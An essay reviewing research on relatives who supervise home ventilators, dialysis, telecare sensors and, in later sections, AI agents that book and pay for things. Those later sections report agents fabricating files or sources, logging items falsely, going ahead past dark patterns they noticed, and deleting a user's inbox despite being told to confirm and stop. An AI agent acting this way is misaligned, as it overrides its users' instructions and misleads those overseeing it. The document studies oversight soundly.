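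Relatives of a child who is ventilated at home must also handle emergencies. A machine supports the child's breathing through a mask or a tracheostomy (a tube in the windpipe). *An Evaluation of a Continuing Education Program for Family Caregivers* (Boroughs, 2017) describes refresher training for the families of 11 children with a muscle-wasting disease. In a mock bedroom with a mannequin, parents and other carers faced emergencies such as a power cut, a ventilator fault, or a tube that had come out and would not go back in. They first responded without help, then a nurse corrected their technique, and they repeated the scenarios without prompting.

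The sessions lasted about four hours, and all but one carer improved on a written test. Three months later, nurse managers watched carers look after their own child, which could include changing the tracheostomy tube, and judged everyone they assessed to be proficient. The study had no comparison group, and Boroughs worked for the company that ran the training. Some carers panicked or could not remember so much from a single session.

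Simulation can also correct false confidence. In *Simulation-based education to improve emergency management skills in caregivers of tracheostomy patients*, some carers began with high confidence and lost it as they saw how complicated a real emergency would be. Their loss of confidence was probably a sign of learning. This makes confidence a poor measure of success, yet *Use of Simulation in Educating Caregivers of Children With Tracheostomies*, a review of such programmes, found that few studies assessed long-term competence.

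Ordinary practice is often worse than these programmes. *Analysis of paediatric long-term ventilation incidents in the community* (Nawaz, Page and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey of parents and nurses in which 63% did not know about the alarms for a dislodged tracheostomy tube and 52% did not understand high-pressure alarms. It also cites a finding that only 56% of hospitals starting patients on home ventilation checked after discharge whether the family or patient was using and cleaning the equipment correctly.

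Nawaz and colleagues analysed 220 incident reports from England and Wales. Parents were worried about staff competence in 12 of the reports, and a staff member had fallen asleep while caring for the child in nine. Some parents therefore have to supervise the staff as well as the machine.

A better-designed course may not give better results. In *Standardised training for reducing peritoneal dialysis-related infection*, Chow, Boudville and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 42 dialysis units in Australia and New Zealand either to a new standard curriculum for nurses and patients or to their existing training. Infections occurred in 296 of 667 patients (44%) with the new curriculum and 297 of 795 (37%) with the existing training. After adjustment for competing outcomes, the risk was 23% higher with the new curriculum (confidence interval 0.4% to 51%), so the true difference may be very small.

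Both groups had training, so the trial is not evidence that families would do better without any. The curriculum may have displaced something useful that nurses had been doing for individual patients. The University of Queensland's *Clinical trial a step forward in easing kidney dialysis shortfall* (2026) reports that the investigators are still looking for the reason. One of them, Yeoungjee Cho, says in Whitehead's *Largest at-home dialysis study evaluates training methods to reduce infections* (2026) that many units had no competency assessment when the team surveyed them. *Peritoneal dialysis training and interventions* (2026), a review, finds some evidence for assessing people before training and adapting the teaching to them.

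### How quickly skills fade

Good training does not last by itself. Gursu and colleagues report that in earlier studies more than half of peritoneal dialysis patients had departed from the standard procedure by the sixth month, most often in how they washed their hands. These errors predicted later peritonitis. The patients had plenty of practice, since dialysis is part of their daily life, but they had probably taken a shortcut, seen no harm from it, and made it a habit.

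People also forget how to handle emergencies that rarely happen. Boroughs notes that a family may go for years without one and then struggle to remember what to do. The daughter would get little practice too, since her father's detector would send fewer than two true fall alerts in six months at the rate in the earlier example. *Pediatric Chronic Tracheostomy Care*, a randomised trial of a course for homecare nurses, found that the gain in confidence lasted six months but not twelve. Relatives might lose it sooner, because these nurses did such work for a living.

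Retraining can restore some of what people lose. *Frequent patient retraining at home reduces the risks of peritoneal dialysis-related infections* compared visits every one to three months with only two visits soon after dialysis began. Patients visited frequently had fewer infections overall, and the visits also reduced the risk of a first peritonitis among those aged 60 or over. However, in a trial of 671 patients described by Gursu and colleagues, the total infection rate was about the same in the retraining group as in the control group. Nurses watched each patient in the retraining group carry out the procedure, gave them a 24-question test, and found that 29% needed more training.

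The form of retraining may explain part of this disagreement. In another study that Gursu and colleagues cite, retraining helped when staff inspected the patient's technique, but spoken instruction alone had no significant effect on peritonitis. People often do not notice that they have started taking a shortcut, so they cannot ask about it. A Brazilian study of 2,243 patients also linked lower risk to more than 15 hours of training, in sessions of less than an hour a day. This association does not prove that the schedule lowered the risk, but it suggests spreading training out. Families usually get all of theirs on the day of installation.

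### What could transfer to an AI agent

A dialysis trainee learns one narrow procedure with a known set of failures. *Risk assessment of failure during transitioning from in-centre to home haemodialysis* reports that two teams ranked the possible failures in advance and put problems with access to the blood vessels at the top. The trainee can ring a nurse and can usually go back to hospital dialysis, and the programme can decide that someone is not ready to dialyse at home. A consumer AI product typically has a broad task, no complete list of failures and no expert for the user to ring. The company that sells it also has little reason to turn away a customer who would fail a test.

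The AKTIVE researchers planned a complete hazard analysis of telecare, which would have identified and ranked the risks, but they could not finish it because the service was too complicated. An AI agent that can message anyone and buy anything would be much harder to analyse.

The easiest part of the training to borrow is practising responses that work whatever the cause. If a child's ventilator stops, a parent can pump air by hand with a resuscitation bag before finding out whether the machine has broken or lost power. The daughter could learn to pause the agent, look up what it has done since yesterday, block its access to her father's bank account and pay a bill herself. She could demonstrate all this, as in teach-back, before the agent handles any money. But this practice would not teach her to notice a problem, and while a stopped ventilator should sound an alarm, an agent may pay the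 wrong firm without any sign of trouble.

Narrowing the agent's task would help the daughter notice errors. If the agent could pay only the gas, water and phone companies, and no more than £150 at a time, most remaining errors would be wrong, late, missing or duplicate payments. She could practise spotting each kind with invented bills. Practice would still help with a broader agent, but ten invented errors might teach her to look only for similar ones.

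The timing of retraining in dialysis could also be a model for AI agents. Dialysis guidelines call for retraining at least once a year, and after an infection, a hospital stay, a change in the person's eyesight or dexterity, or a change of carer. For an agent, retraining might follow an error, a new permission, a major software update or a change in which relative supervises it. An update matters because it can change how the agent behaves, making what the relative learned out of date.

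The nurse is hardest to replace, because the nurses in the heart-failure study knew the device, had seen the home and could interpret the readings. Staff on a vendor's helpline might know the product, but perhaps not why the agent took a particular step, and they would know nothing about the father. An experienced friend could at least sit with the daughter for the first few payments, as a nurse does for the first dialysis at home. Nobody seems to have tested such training for relatives who supervise AI agents, so we can only guess its value from other tasks.

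### Who can learn and use these skills

Many carers are much older than the average of 51, and nearly one in five has a disability, according to the National Alliance for Caregiving. Age affects who completes demanding training. Patients who failed home haemodialysis training were 64 on average, compared with 57 for those who succeeded, and more often had several illnesses. An 80-year-old woman who supervises her husband's equipment may have the same difficulties with a long course, and may not hear its alerts.

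Some access problems need a change to the equipment rather than more instruction. One 93-year-old AKTIVE participant often failed to cancel false alarms. Her daughter thought her mother could not hear the base unit, but the mother said she could not get past the furniture to reach it in time. Teaching her which button to press would solve neither problem.

Research tends to leave out the people with the greatest difficulties. *Informal Caregivers’ Perceptions of Self-Efficacy and Subjective Well-Being When Using Telecare* (Hvalič-Touzery, Smole-Orehek and Dolničar, 2022) studied 22 relatives in Slovenia, 14 of whom had a system that sent emergency alerts only to them. The study accepted only relatives who owned a smartphone and excluded anyone with poor sight or hearing, so its findings about carers' confidence come from the relatives most likely to manage the technology. *Simulation training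 in the pediatric tracheostomy and home ventilator population*, a planned trial, requires carers to speak and read English. This makes the teaching easier to standardise, but it excludes families who cannot read the ventilator's manual and may need the training most.

Fear of doing damage can also stop people from using what they know. A man in the AKTIVE study did not dare touch the red buttons on his equipment in case something went wrong. Another said his wife would not even change the television programme for fear of pressing the wrong button. People with this fear are unlikely to pause an AI agent halfway through a payment. A practice mode with pretend money might help, because they could see which mistakes they can undo.

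A relative may also be the only person available. The National Alliance for Caregiving reports that 53% of carers have other unpaid help, so almost half do not, though some of those may pay for care. Carers without help may be unable to attend a course. *In-Depth Simulated Training in Chicago for Families and Caregivers of Children*, from the Division of Specialized Care for Children, describes a course for parents of children with tracheostomies that runs from 8 am to 4:30 pm on two compulsory days. To attend, a parent on their own would first have to find someone else who can handle the tracheostomy.

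Professionals also rely on other people. Stokke, Melby and colleagues (2021), in *A qualitative study of what care workers do to provide patient safety*, observed and interviewed Norwegian care workers who answer alarms. One had to ring a technician to find out which wire went into which hole. In one municipality, a new system let a busy worker pass an alarm to a colleague, which made staff feel more secure. If the daughter is in a meeting when the kitchen message arrives, her training will not help her father, so teaching her brother or the neighbour the basics might help him more than training her fully.

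## Trials in which relatives received the monitoring data

A relative may receive a true alert, understand it and respond without changing the outcome. The best way to find out whether giving relatives monitoring data helps is to randomly assign them to receive it or not, and compare the outcomes. Such a trial tests the whole sequence from sensor to response, so a finding of no benefit does not by itself show which step failed.

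Few researchers have run trials in which relatives received the monitoring data. In *Telecaregiving for Dementia*, Hill, Min and colleagues (2023) found 61 publications on caring for someone with dementia from a distance. The studies among them most often measured users' opinions of the technology, and Hill and colleagues concluded that there was too little rigorous research on other outcomes.

### Motion sensors and carers' distress

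The Minnesota trial, in which many families failed to report faults, is one of the longest. Gaugler and colleagues randomly assigned 88 carers of people with dementia to have sensors installed in the person's home, and 91 to a comparison group that got a monthly phone call from research staff. The sensors were in places such as the front door, bed, fridge and toilet, and software learned the person's usual pattern so it could alert the carer to anything unusual. Carers could choose which events to be alerted to, such as the person getting out of bed at night or staying too long in the bathroom.

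Relatives could also open an online dashboard with regular reports of sensor activity, and the researchers encouraged them to share these reports with the person's doctor. Otherwise, families decided for themselves what to do with the information. No professional watched the data for them.

Over 18 months, the sensors had no detectable effect on carers' depression, sense of overload or feeling of being trapped in the role. Gaugler and colleagues had also expected carers to feel more competent and confident, but those scores changed so little in either group that the researchers left them out of the main comparison. The trial therefore provides weaker evidence about competence and confidence.

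The trial was large enough to detect only moderate or large effects, and it could easily have missed a benefit that reached only some families. In a comparison of everyone assigned to each group, roughly:

average effect = share of families who act on the alerts × effect on those who act

Gaugler and colleagues report that many carers turned the sensors off or did not change their daily care in response to alerts. This could hide a benefit to families who did act on them. Suppose that alerts reduce distress by half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, in families who act on them, but that only two in five families (an invented figure) do. The average effect is then 0.2 standard deviations, which a trial of 179 carers would usually miss.

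To find out why, the researchers interviewed 30 carers who had the sensors, half of whom had rated the system highly and half poorly. The interviews and survey comments suggest that many carers had little use for alerts. About 59% of the carers with sensors lived with the person, and a bathroom sensor adds little for someone in the next room. Other carers needed the system less as their circumstances changed. One woman said she had not used it at all. She had live-in help for a summer, then her son moved in, and then she lost her job and was at home nearly all the time.

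Dementia also progressed in ways families had not foreseen. When she enrolled, a 67-year-old woman had expected the man she cared for to start wandering, which the sensors were meant to detect. She said he had declined but had not started to wander.

Some carers had trouble with the alerts. One, a 54-year-old man, got repeated calls at first and did not know which button to press. He was happier once the system emailed him instead of calling between midnight and six. This let him sleep, but an email was unlikely to wake him, so the system probably lost most of its value at night.

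The supervised person could also object. One man came to resent the sensors and asked why anyone had to know how often he went to the bathroom or opened the fridge. Eight of the 88 families had the system removed early, either because the carer asked or because the person with dementia no longer agreed to it.

Several of the clearest benefits came from patterns over days or weeks. A 74-year-old man used the records to support his request that a doctor do something about the poor sleep of the person he cared for. He could also see that the person slept better with a breathing machine for sleep apnoea. Another carer saw that a new medicine had lengthened someone's sleep. Single alerts mattered more to a few families as the dementia got worse. One woman said the alerts gave her a few minutes in which she hoped she could prevent a disaster.

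Carers who rated the system after 18 months gave the alerts an average of 4.2 out of 5 for helpfulness. But only 42 of the 88 carers gave ratings, and those who had given up on the sensors had less reason to respond. The carers were volunteers, and 97% were non-Hispanic white, so other families might have used the system differently.

ATTILA, an English trial of telecare for people with dementia, had a similar result for carers. *The impact of assistive technology on burden and psychological well‐being* (Davies, Brini and colleagues, 2020) compared carers whose relative had a full package of equipment with carers whose relative had only basic alarms. After 24 weeks, the two groups did not differ in burden, anxiety or depression. One explanation Davies and colleagues offer is that the carers were not very distressed to begin with, which left little room for improvement. The data were also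 incomplete. Only 354 of a possible 495 carers gave their age, and so many had dropped out by two years that the researchers analysed only the first 24 weeks.

### Falls, emergency visits and moves into care

Monitoring could help the supervised person even if the carer feels no better. *A Mixed-Methods, Randomized, Controlled Evaluation of Remote Activity Monitoring* (Gaugler, Rosebush and colleagues, 2022) analysed falls, wandering and use of health services among the 179 families in Minnesota. People with sensors had lower odds of an emergency department visit and fell less often.

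A sensor might prevent a fall if it wakes a carer in the same house, who then helps the person to the toilet. But the source is a short conference abstract that does not give the size of either effect. The result for falls was at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05), and the researchers tested several outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. They mention no benefit for wandering or hospital admissions. The data came from surveys of carers who knew whether they had sensors.

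Canadian researchers used official health records, which do not depend on a carer's memory, to test a similar system. *Caring Near and Far by Connecting Community-Based Clients and Family Member/Friend Caregivers* (Donelle, Regan and colleagues, 2020) describes the plan. People aged 65 or over who received home care and were at risk of needing a higher level of care would get either their usual services or those services plus monitoring for a year. The equipment could include motion sensors, cameras, door contacts, pressure mats and a sensor that detected missed medication.

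Only the relative received the alerts, by email, text or phone call. The relative could then, for example, ring the person being monitored, look at the camera, arrange extra help or call an ambulance. Professionals heard about a problem only if the relative told them, so the trial is an unusually direct test of relying on relatives.

The results are inconclusive. Donelle, Hiebert and colleagues (2025), in *Passive Remote Monitoring Technologies’ Influence on Home Care Clients’ Ability to Stay*, analysed 313 pairs of patients and carers, 105 of them with monitoring. They counted how many patients moved into long-term care or went into hospital to wait for a place. In Ontario, 17% of monitored patients did so within a year, compared with 24% of the others. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of these moves in the two groups, was 0.7 in Ontario (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.4) and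 1.1 in Nova Scotia (0.3 to 3.7). A ratio below 1 favours monitoring, so both intervals include a large benefit as well as harm.

The trial was too small for its purpose. The researchers had planned to recruit 480 pairs and expected 41% of patients in the comparison group to enter care, which implies more than 150 such events in all. They recorded at most 50, partly because they excluded data from after February 2020, when families began to avoid hospitals and care homes because of the pandemic. Donelle and colleagues see a promising trend, but that seems too generous, since only the Ontario result points towards a benefit and it could easily be due to chance.

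Their figures for emergency departments are even harder to interpret. In Ontario, the share of monitored patients who went to one fell from 84% in the year before the trial to 65% in the year after they joined, but the group had only 37 people. In Nova Scotia, the average number of visits rose from 0.9 to 1.5 in a monitored group of only 34. Both figures compare the monitored group with its own past, not with the unmonitored group. Health officials in Nova Scotia suggested that some families there use hospital as a quicker route to a place in long-term care. Donelle and colleagues add that sensors may have shown relatives that someone needed more help.

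As in Minnesota, many of the relatives were already in the home with the patient. In Ontario, more than 80% lived with the patient, and they reported giving an average of more than 100 hours of care a week. Relatives who monitor from elsewhere, such as a daughter at work, have more to gain from an alert, but the trial included few of them, at least in Ontario. *Key informant perceptions of challenges and facilitators to implementing passive remote monitoring* (Warner, Weeks and colleagues) summarises interviews with relatives in the Nova Scotia part of the trial, who felt that monitoring had helped them prevent bad events and improved their own well-being. The trial was too small to confirm or refute this.

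The largest of these trials, ATTILA, randomly assigned 495 people with dementia in 11 parts of England to two groups (Howard, Gathercole and colleagues, 2021, *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living*). A professional assessed what equipment each person needed. After that, 248 people could receive everything suitable, such as reminders, monitors and sensors, along with response services. The other 247 could receive only smoke and carbon monoxide detectors and a pendant alarm.

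People with the full package entered care more slowly, but the difference could have been chance after adjustment for how well people managed daily tasks at the start (hazard ratio 0.84, 0.63 to 1.12). The unadjusted ratio was 0.75, but the group with the full package happened to start out more able to manage these tasks, which strongly predicted who would stay at home. The equipment also did not reduce the number of people who had a serious event involving a fall, which was 86 with the full package and 88 without.

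The reasons for moving into care differed between the groups. Five people with the full package moved because of wandering, compared with 13 in the other group, but 12 moved because of safety concerns, compared with 4. These numbers are small. Howard and colleagues suggest that the equipment may have made people more aware of dangers. If a door sensor showed a daughter that her father had gone out at three in the morning twice in a week, she might well decide sooner that he could not live alone. His move would count as a failure of telecare in the trial, although it could be the right decision for him.

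People with the full package also rated their own quality of life lower. Over two years, the difference was 0.105 quality-adjusted life years, or about 38 days in full health. This is weak evidence of harm, because many ratings were missing and the calculation did not adjust for differences between the groups at the start. The groups did not differ in how much people's ratings had changed since the start, or in the ratings that carers gave on their behalf. Harm is still a possibility worth considering, because some people with dementia and their carers told interviewers that the equipment disrupted their daily lives.

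Howard and colleagues also found a poor match between people's assessed needs, the equipment assessors recommended and the equipment installed. The trial therefore tested telecare as English councils were providing it between 2013 and about 2018, which the researchers argue makes the results more relevant to ordinary services. Well-chosen equipment might do better.

The main limitation of ATTILA as evidence about relatives is that Howard and colleagues do not report how many alarms went to family members and how many to professionals. About half of the people in the trial lived with a carer who could respond without any alert, while others may have relied mainly on a monitoring centre. Some relatives may therefore have done nearly all of the responding and others hardly any. The results are for the telecare package as a whole, and the relatives' contribution cannot be separated from them.

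### Reports with suggested actions

*A Mobile Health Intervention Supporting Heart Failure Patients and Their Informal Caregivers* (Piette, Striplin and colleagues, 2015) reports a US trial that isolates the relative's part much better. Every patient chose a "CarePartner", a relative or friend who lived elsewhere. The researchers randomly assigned 372 patients and analysed 331. All patients received a weekly automated phone call for a year, in which they answered health questions by pressing keys and heard advice based on their answers. If a patient reported worsening breathlessness or a large weight gain, which can mean that fluid is building up, the system faxed their clinician.

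For half of the patients, the system also emailed the CarePartner after each completed call. The email explained in plain language what the patient's answers meant for the risk of a flare-up and suggested how to help. The researchers asked CarePartners to phone the patient every week to go through the report, and advised them on how to encourage the patient without causing conflict. Because both groups had the calls and the clinician alerts, any difference between the groups should come from involving the CarePartner.

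Patients completed 90% of the calls, so a typical CarePartner received about 43 emails in the year. One call in nine led to an urgent alert, so most emails reported no emergency, but they came at an expected time and often contained something small to discuss, such as salt or missed tablets. They also made failures easier to notice, because a week without an email meant that the patient had not completed the call or the system had failed.

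Quality of life, the primary outcome, did not differ between the groups at 6 or 12 months, and neither did an overall measure of how well patients looked after themselves. The share of patients who reported taking their medication exactly as prescribed was higher among those with an informed CarePartner, by 8.8 percentage points at 6 months and 13.8 at 12 months (66.4% against 52.6%). If the 12-month difference is real, about one more patient in seven in that group was taking their medication as prescribed.

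The patients knew which group they were in, and nobody counted tablets or checked pharmacy records. They also had a reason to exaggerate in the weekly calls, because a father who admitted to missing his tablets could expect his daughter to read about it and ring him. Piette and colleagues acknowledge that patients may have wanted to avoid worrying their CarePartner or causing conflict. They argue that such bias usually appears at once and fades, whereas some of the improvements in symptoms took months to emerge. This is a reasonable defence of the symptom results, but not of the results for reported medication use, which differed between the groups throughout.

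By the end of the year, an estimated 50% of patients with an informed CarePartner reported frequent breathlessness in a given week, compared with 61% of the other patients. Those with an informed CarePartner also reported fewer sudden weight gains. But the number of urgent alerts to clinicians over the whole year did not differ between the groups, so any improvement in symptoms was late or modest. The researchers tested many outcomes, so a few of these differences could be due to chance.

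The emails may also have changed the relationship. At 12 months, 27% of patients whose CarePartner received the emails said they regularly felt sad, angry, guilty or otherwise upset when talking to that person, compared with 40% of the other patients. Piette and colleagues also report that CarePartners who had been under the most strain at the start improved more if they received the emails. One possible reason is that CarePartners could start a conversation from the report instead of interrogating the patient about his tablets. Nearly all the patients were male veterans, so families of women with heart failure might respond differently.

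A newer study from South Korea gave relatives more information and support. Son, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Evaluation of a Patient–Family Caregiver Dyad mHealth Intervention*, followed 70 pairs of heart failure patients and family carers for six months. In 35 pairs, the patient and carer had linked apps. Carers could see the blood pressure, symptoms and salt intake that the patient had entered, and could send reminders. A chatbot sent both of them scripted information and encouragement three times a week, and two research assistants answered questions. The other 35 pairs received only usual care.

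Patients with the programme improved by 4.7 points more than the comparison group in looking after themselves, on a scale from 9 to 45. Carers' contribution to this care differed by 8.8 points on a similar scale, but more than half of that gap arose because carers in the comparison group reported doing less over time. At six months, quality of life was slightly better for patients and carers with the programme. Carers' burden did not change, although they spent an average of 70 minutes a week on the app.

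These results are weaker evidence than those from the American trial. The researchers recruited the comparison group first and the programme group afterwards, rather than assigning pairs at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways that nobody measured. All the main outcomes were self-reported. The programme also included education, goal-setting and contact with research staff, any of which could have helped even if the carer never saw a reading.

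### Raw alerts and interpreted summaries

Results were more encouraging in the studies that gave relatives an explanation or advice along with the data. If a daughter's phone shows "Movement in bedroom, 2:14 am", she has to remember how often her father usually gets up, decide whether this is unusual, guess at a cause and choose what to do. A weekly message could instead tell her that he got up about four times a night this week, compared with once a night last month, and suggest that she ask whether he is in pain. She would not have to find the pattern herself, though she would still have to judge his answer.

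The Minnesota families had summaries of the data on their dashboard, but they had to open them and work out what they meant. The carer who took sleep records to a doctor did this without help. Others had the same kind of information but could not use it. One 71-year-old woman said she had tried but felt lost.

However, the trials differ in much more than the form of the message.

| Trial | What relatives received | Suggested actions | Who else could respond | Relatives living with the person |
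|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota (Gaugler and colleagues) | Alerts about unusual activity, online reports | None reported | Nobody, unless the family asked | 59% |
| Canada (Donelle and colleagues) | Alerts about unusual events | None reported with each alert | Professionals, if the relative told them | Over 80% in Ontario, about two-thirds in Nova Scotia |
| ATTILA (Howard and colleagues) | Not reported | Not reported | Response services, share not reported | 48% |
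| CarePartner (Piette and colleagues) | Weekly email in plain language | Yes | Clinicians, who received urgent alerts | None |
| South Korea (Son and colleagues) | Patient's records, scripted messages | Yes | Research staff, who answered questions | 83% |

The supervised people also had different conditions. Piette and colleagues excluded anyone with a diagnosis of dementia, so a CarePartner could ring the patient, agree on a plan and expect him to remember it. A carer in Minnesota often could not do this, and might have had to go to the person and deal with the problem herself, however clear the message was.

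Helping with medication also differs from responding to falls. A heart failure patient takes tablets every day, so a relative has hundreds of chances a year to help, and a reminder the next day is still useful. The father in the earlier example falls once in 100 days. A weekly email would be useless while he is on the floor, and even a perfect alert would come after he has fallen. The alert's main benefit would be to bring help sooner. None of these trials reported how long people waited for help after a fall, so they could have missed the outcome that an alert is most likely to improve.

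The apparent advantage of summaries also depends on which outcomes one compares. Neither the Minnesota trial nor the CarePartner trial found a difference in its main outcomes. The emails look better because patients reported taking their tablets more reliably, but that was a secondary result, and the Minnesota sensors also had favourable secondary results, for falls and emergency visits. Comparing only the main outcomes would suggest that neither approach works, although the best secondary results could suggest that both do.

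Professional support is another possible explanation. In the CarePartner trial, clinicians received the urgent alerts, so relatives could concentrate on encouragement and did not have to decide alone whether a weight gain was dangerous. The emails might have helped less without this support, though it cannot explain the difference between the trial's two groups, since both had it. Gaugler and colleagues think that families in Minnesota needed more professional help to adapt the system and use its information.

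Summaries can also hide errors that raw data would reveal. The CarePartner emails repeated what patients had said on the phone, so if a father wrongly said he had taken every tablet, his daughter would receive a reassuring report. A weekly average of motion sensor data could hide one very bad night.

A trial could separate the effect of the message from these other differences by giving every family the same sensors and urgent alerts. A randomly chosen half of the relatives would also receive a weekly explanation with a suggested action. The researchers would record what each relative did after every message and how soon someone reached the monitored person after a fall. They should recruit mainly relatives who live elsewhere, since those who live with the person have less need of either kind of message.

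## Checking and approving an AI agent's actions

When an AI agent books appointments and pays bills for her father, the daughter has to judge its actions as well as any data about him. A fall detector can only miss a fall or report one that did not happen, but an agent can go wrong in many more ways. It may choose the wrong firm, book the wrong day, or sign him up for a service he does not need.

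These errors tend to look reasonable, since booking the wrong firm produces the same kind of confirmation as booking the right one. The daughter also learns about them mainly from the agent's account, which can be false. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, agents made up a file or replaced a source they could not reach with another.

A relative may also find out what an agent is doing too late to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, describes agents that return control only after the action that matters, and others that carry on after someone tries to interrupt them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher instructed an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop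 when she told it to.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose the daughter types: "Book a boiler service for Dad before November, under £100." The table follows this invented task through to the end.

| Stage | What the agent does | What she can see | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Receives the request | Her own words | She did not mention that he eats next door on Thursdays |
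| Plan | Lists its intended steps | "Find local engineers, compare prices, book, pay" | Nothing in the plan settles whether prices include a call-out charge |
| Steps | Picks a firm at £79, finds no call-out charge and assumes there is none, leaves a box ticked for a monthly repair plan | A long action trace with screenshots, if she opens it | One line about the charge and one small box in a screenshot |
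| Approval request | Pauses before paying | "Pay £79 to book Thursday at 1 pm?" | Her approval also starts the repair plan |
| Final report | Sends a summary | "Boiler service booked, under budget" | The extra costs, until the bills arrive |

The approval request is her last chance to prevent these mistakes. She can catch the wrong day from the request because she knows her father's habits. But the request does not mention the repair plan or the call-out charge, so to catch those mistakes she would have to read the action trace, perhaps on her phone between meetings.

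### Finding errors in an action trace

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington tested how well people find such errors (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). They ran three studies, each with 12 people, using Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and shows its plan, steps and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three everyday tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again, but many completed attempts still ended with a wrong result.

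| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a particular pizza in an online basket | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The most common error in the aquarium task was much like the missing call-out charge. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the right answer. In the one failed pizza order, the participant had added two side dishes, and the agent's log listed three items as added. The participant read the log and believed it, although the basket held only two items.

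Some participants had doubts but did not pursue them. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. These error rates would not apply to household tasks in general, because the researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors. But the participants were dividing their attention, as a relative at work would be.

The researchers then compared three ways to summarise a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.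 In the boiler example, the plan is also sensible, but the agent made mistakes in carrying it out.

For the final study, the researchers built a new display that linked the checklist and assumptions to the full trace. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half with the new display and half with the old. When they correctly identified an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old. This difference is about two-thirds of a standard deviation (g = -0.65), but with so few participants, the confidence interval (-1.54 to 0.12) includes zero, so there may be no real difference in speed.

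Participants were only slightly more accurate with the new display, judging 77% of answers correctly compared with 73% with the old one (g = 0.18). The published averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the gain came from two fewer people rejecting a right answer with the new one. When participants missed an error, however, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 compared with 3.6 on a seven-point scale, g = 0.85).

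The checklist's green ticks may have added to this confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's trace, so participants saw a tick beside any requirement the trace wrongly recorded as met. A tick beside "under £100" would also reassure the daughter, even though it rested on the same mistaken assumption as the booking.

Participants in all three studies worked for a large technology firm and had some familiarity with agents, so the results apply to relatives only by inference. Relatives would probably miss more errors involving web pages and software, but they might catch more involving the supervised person, which these tasks did not test. Newer agents should make fewer mistakes than those studied, but that does not make the remaining mistakes easier to find, and people may check less carefully when mistakes are rare.

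### Agents on manipulative web pages

The ticked box for a repair plan is a "dark pattern", a page design that steers people into a choice they might not otherwise make. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 such designs on agents, on people and on people overseeing an agent. They built imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each containing one manipulation.

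The agents sometimes noticed a manipulation and went ahead anyway. One noted in its reasoning that a box for sharing information was already ticked and concluded that it did not need to do anything. Another noticed a duplicate item in the shopping basket but still checked out. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the agents' focus on completing the task, since correcting the problem would have taken an extra step.

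Twenty-two people then did eight of the tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent, doing the other eight. They could pause a recording or skip the rest of it, which counted as stopping the agent. Tang and colleagues write that people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks when they were overseeing the agent, but their table shows this for only ten tasks, with no difference in four and the reverse in two.

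Even that probably overstates how well the overseers did. When Operator worked alone in an earlier phase, it avoided 11 of the manipulations, so people watching it had little to correct. On the other five, it stopped and asked the user what to do, and the overseers did worst on those five.

| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
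| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Important information in disguise | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Each figure comes from only about a dozen people, but together the figures suggest that an agent's question helps if the person can recognise the problem when they look at it. A ticked box is easy to recognise, but many participants considered compulsory registration normal and allowed it.

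Participants also avoided manipulations by being cautious, often stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This works well in an experiment, where an unfinished task has no consequences, but if the daughter did it every time, her father's boiler would not get serviced.

Oversight also narrowed what people looked at. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. One participant, describing a product the agent had clicked on, said "I did not even see other ones". The daughter could similarly check everything about the firm the agent chose and never learn that a better one was available.

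### How people answer approval requests

Nearly all the usage data on approval requests comes from software developers, who have used agents longest. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle these requests, cites a 93% approval rate for requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the study's own survey, only 47.7% of respondents believed they read the requests carefully.

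An approval rate does not show how well people check. Let b be the share of requests that someone should refuse, c the share of those bad requests that they do refuse, and f the share of good requests that they refuse by mistake. Then:

approval rate = b(1 - c) + (1 - b)(1 - f)

If 2% of an agent's requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 98% of all requests, and someone who accepts everything unread approves 100%. Their approval rates are almost the same, even though the second person catches no bad requests. An approval rate of 93% could come from a careful reviewer who receives many bad requests or from someone who refuses 7% of requests at random.

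*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents that work with files, and links 105 of them to problems with user review. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, users lacked the information they needed because the request showed a command but not its effect on their files. A household agent that asks "Submit this form?" would have the same fault if submitting the form also started a monthly payment.

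Experience changes how developers supervise AI agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article on a usage study by Anthropic, reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. According to jc-aiwiki, a personal site that summarises the same study, this share passes 40% among people with at least 750 sessions. But users' interruption rate also rises with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

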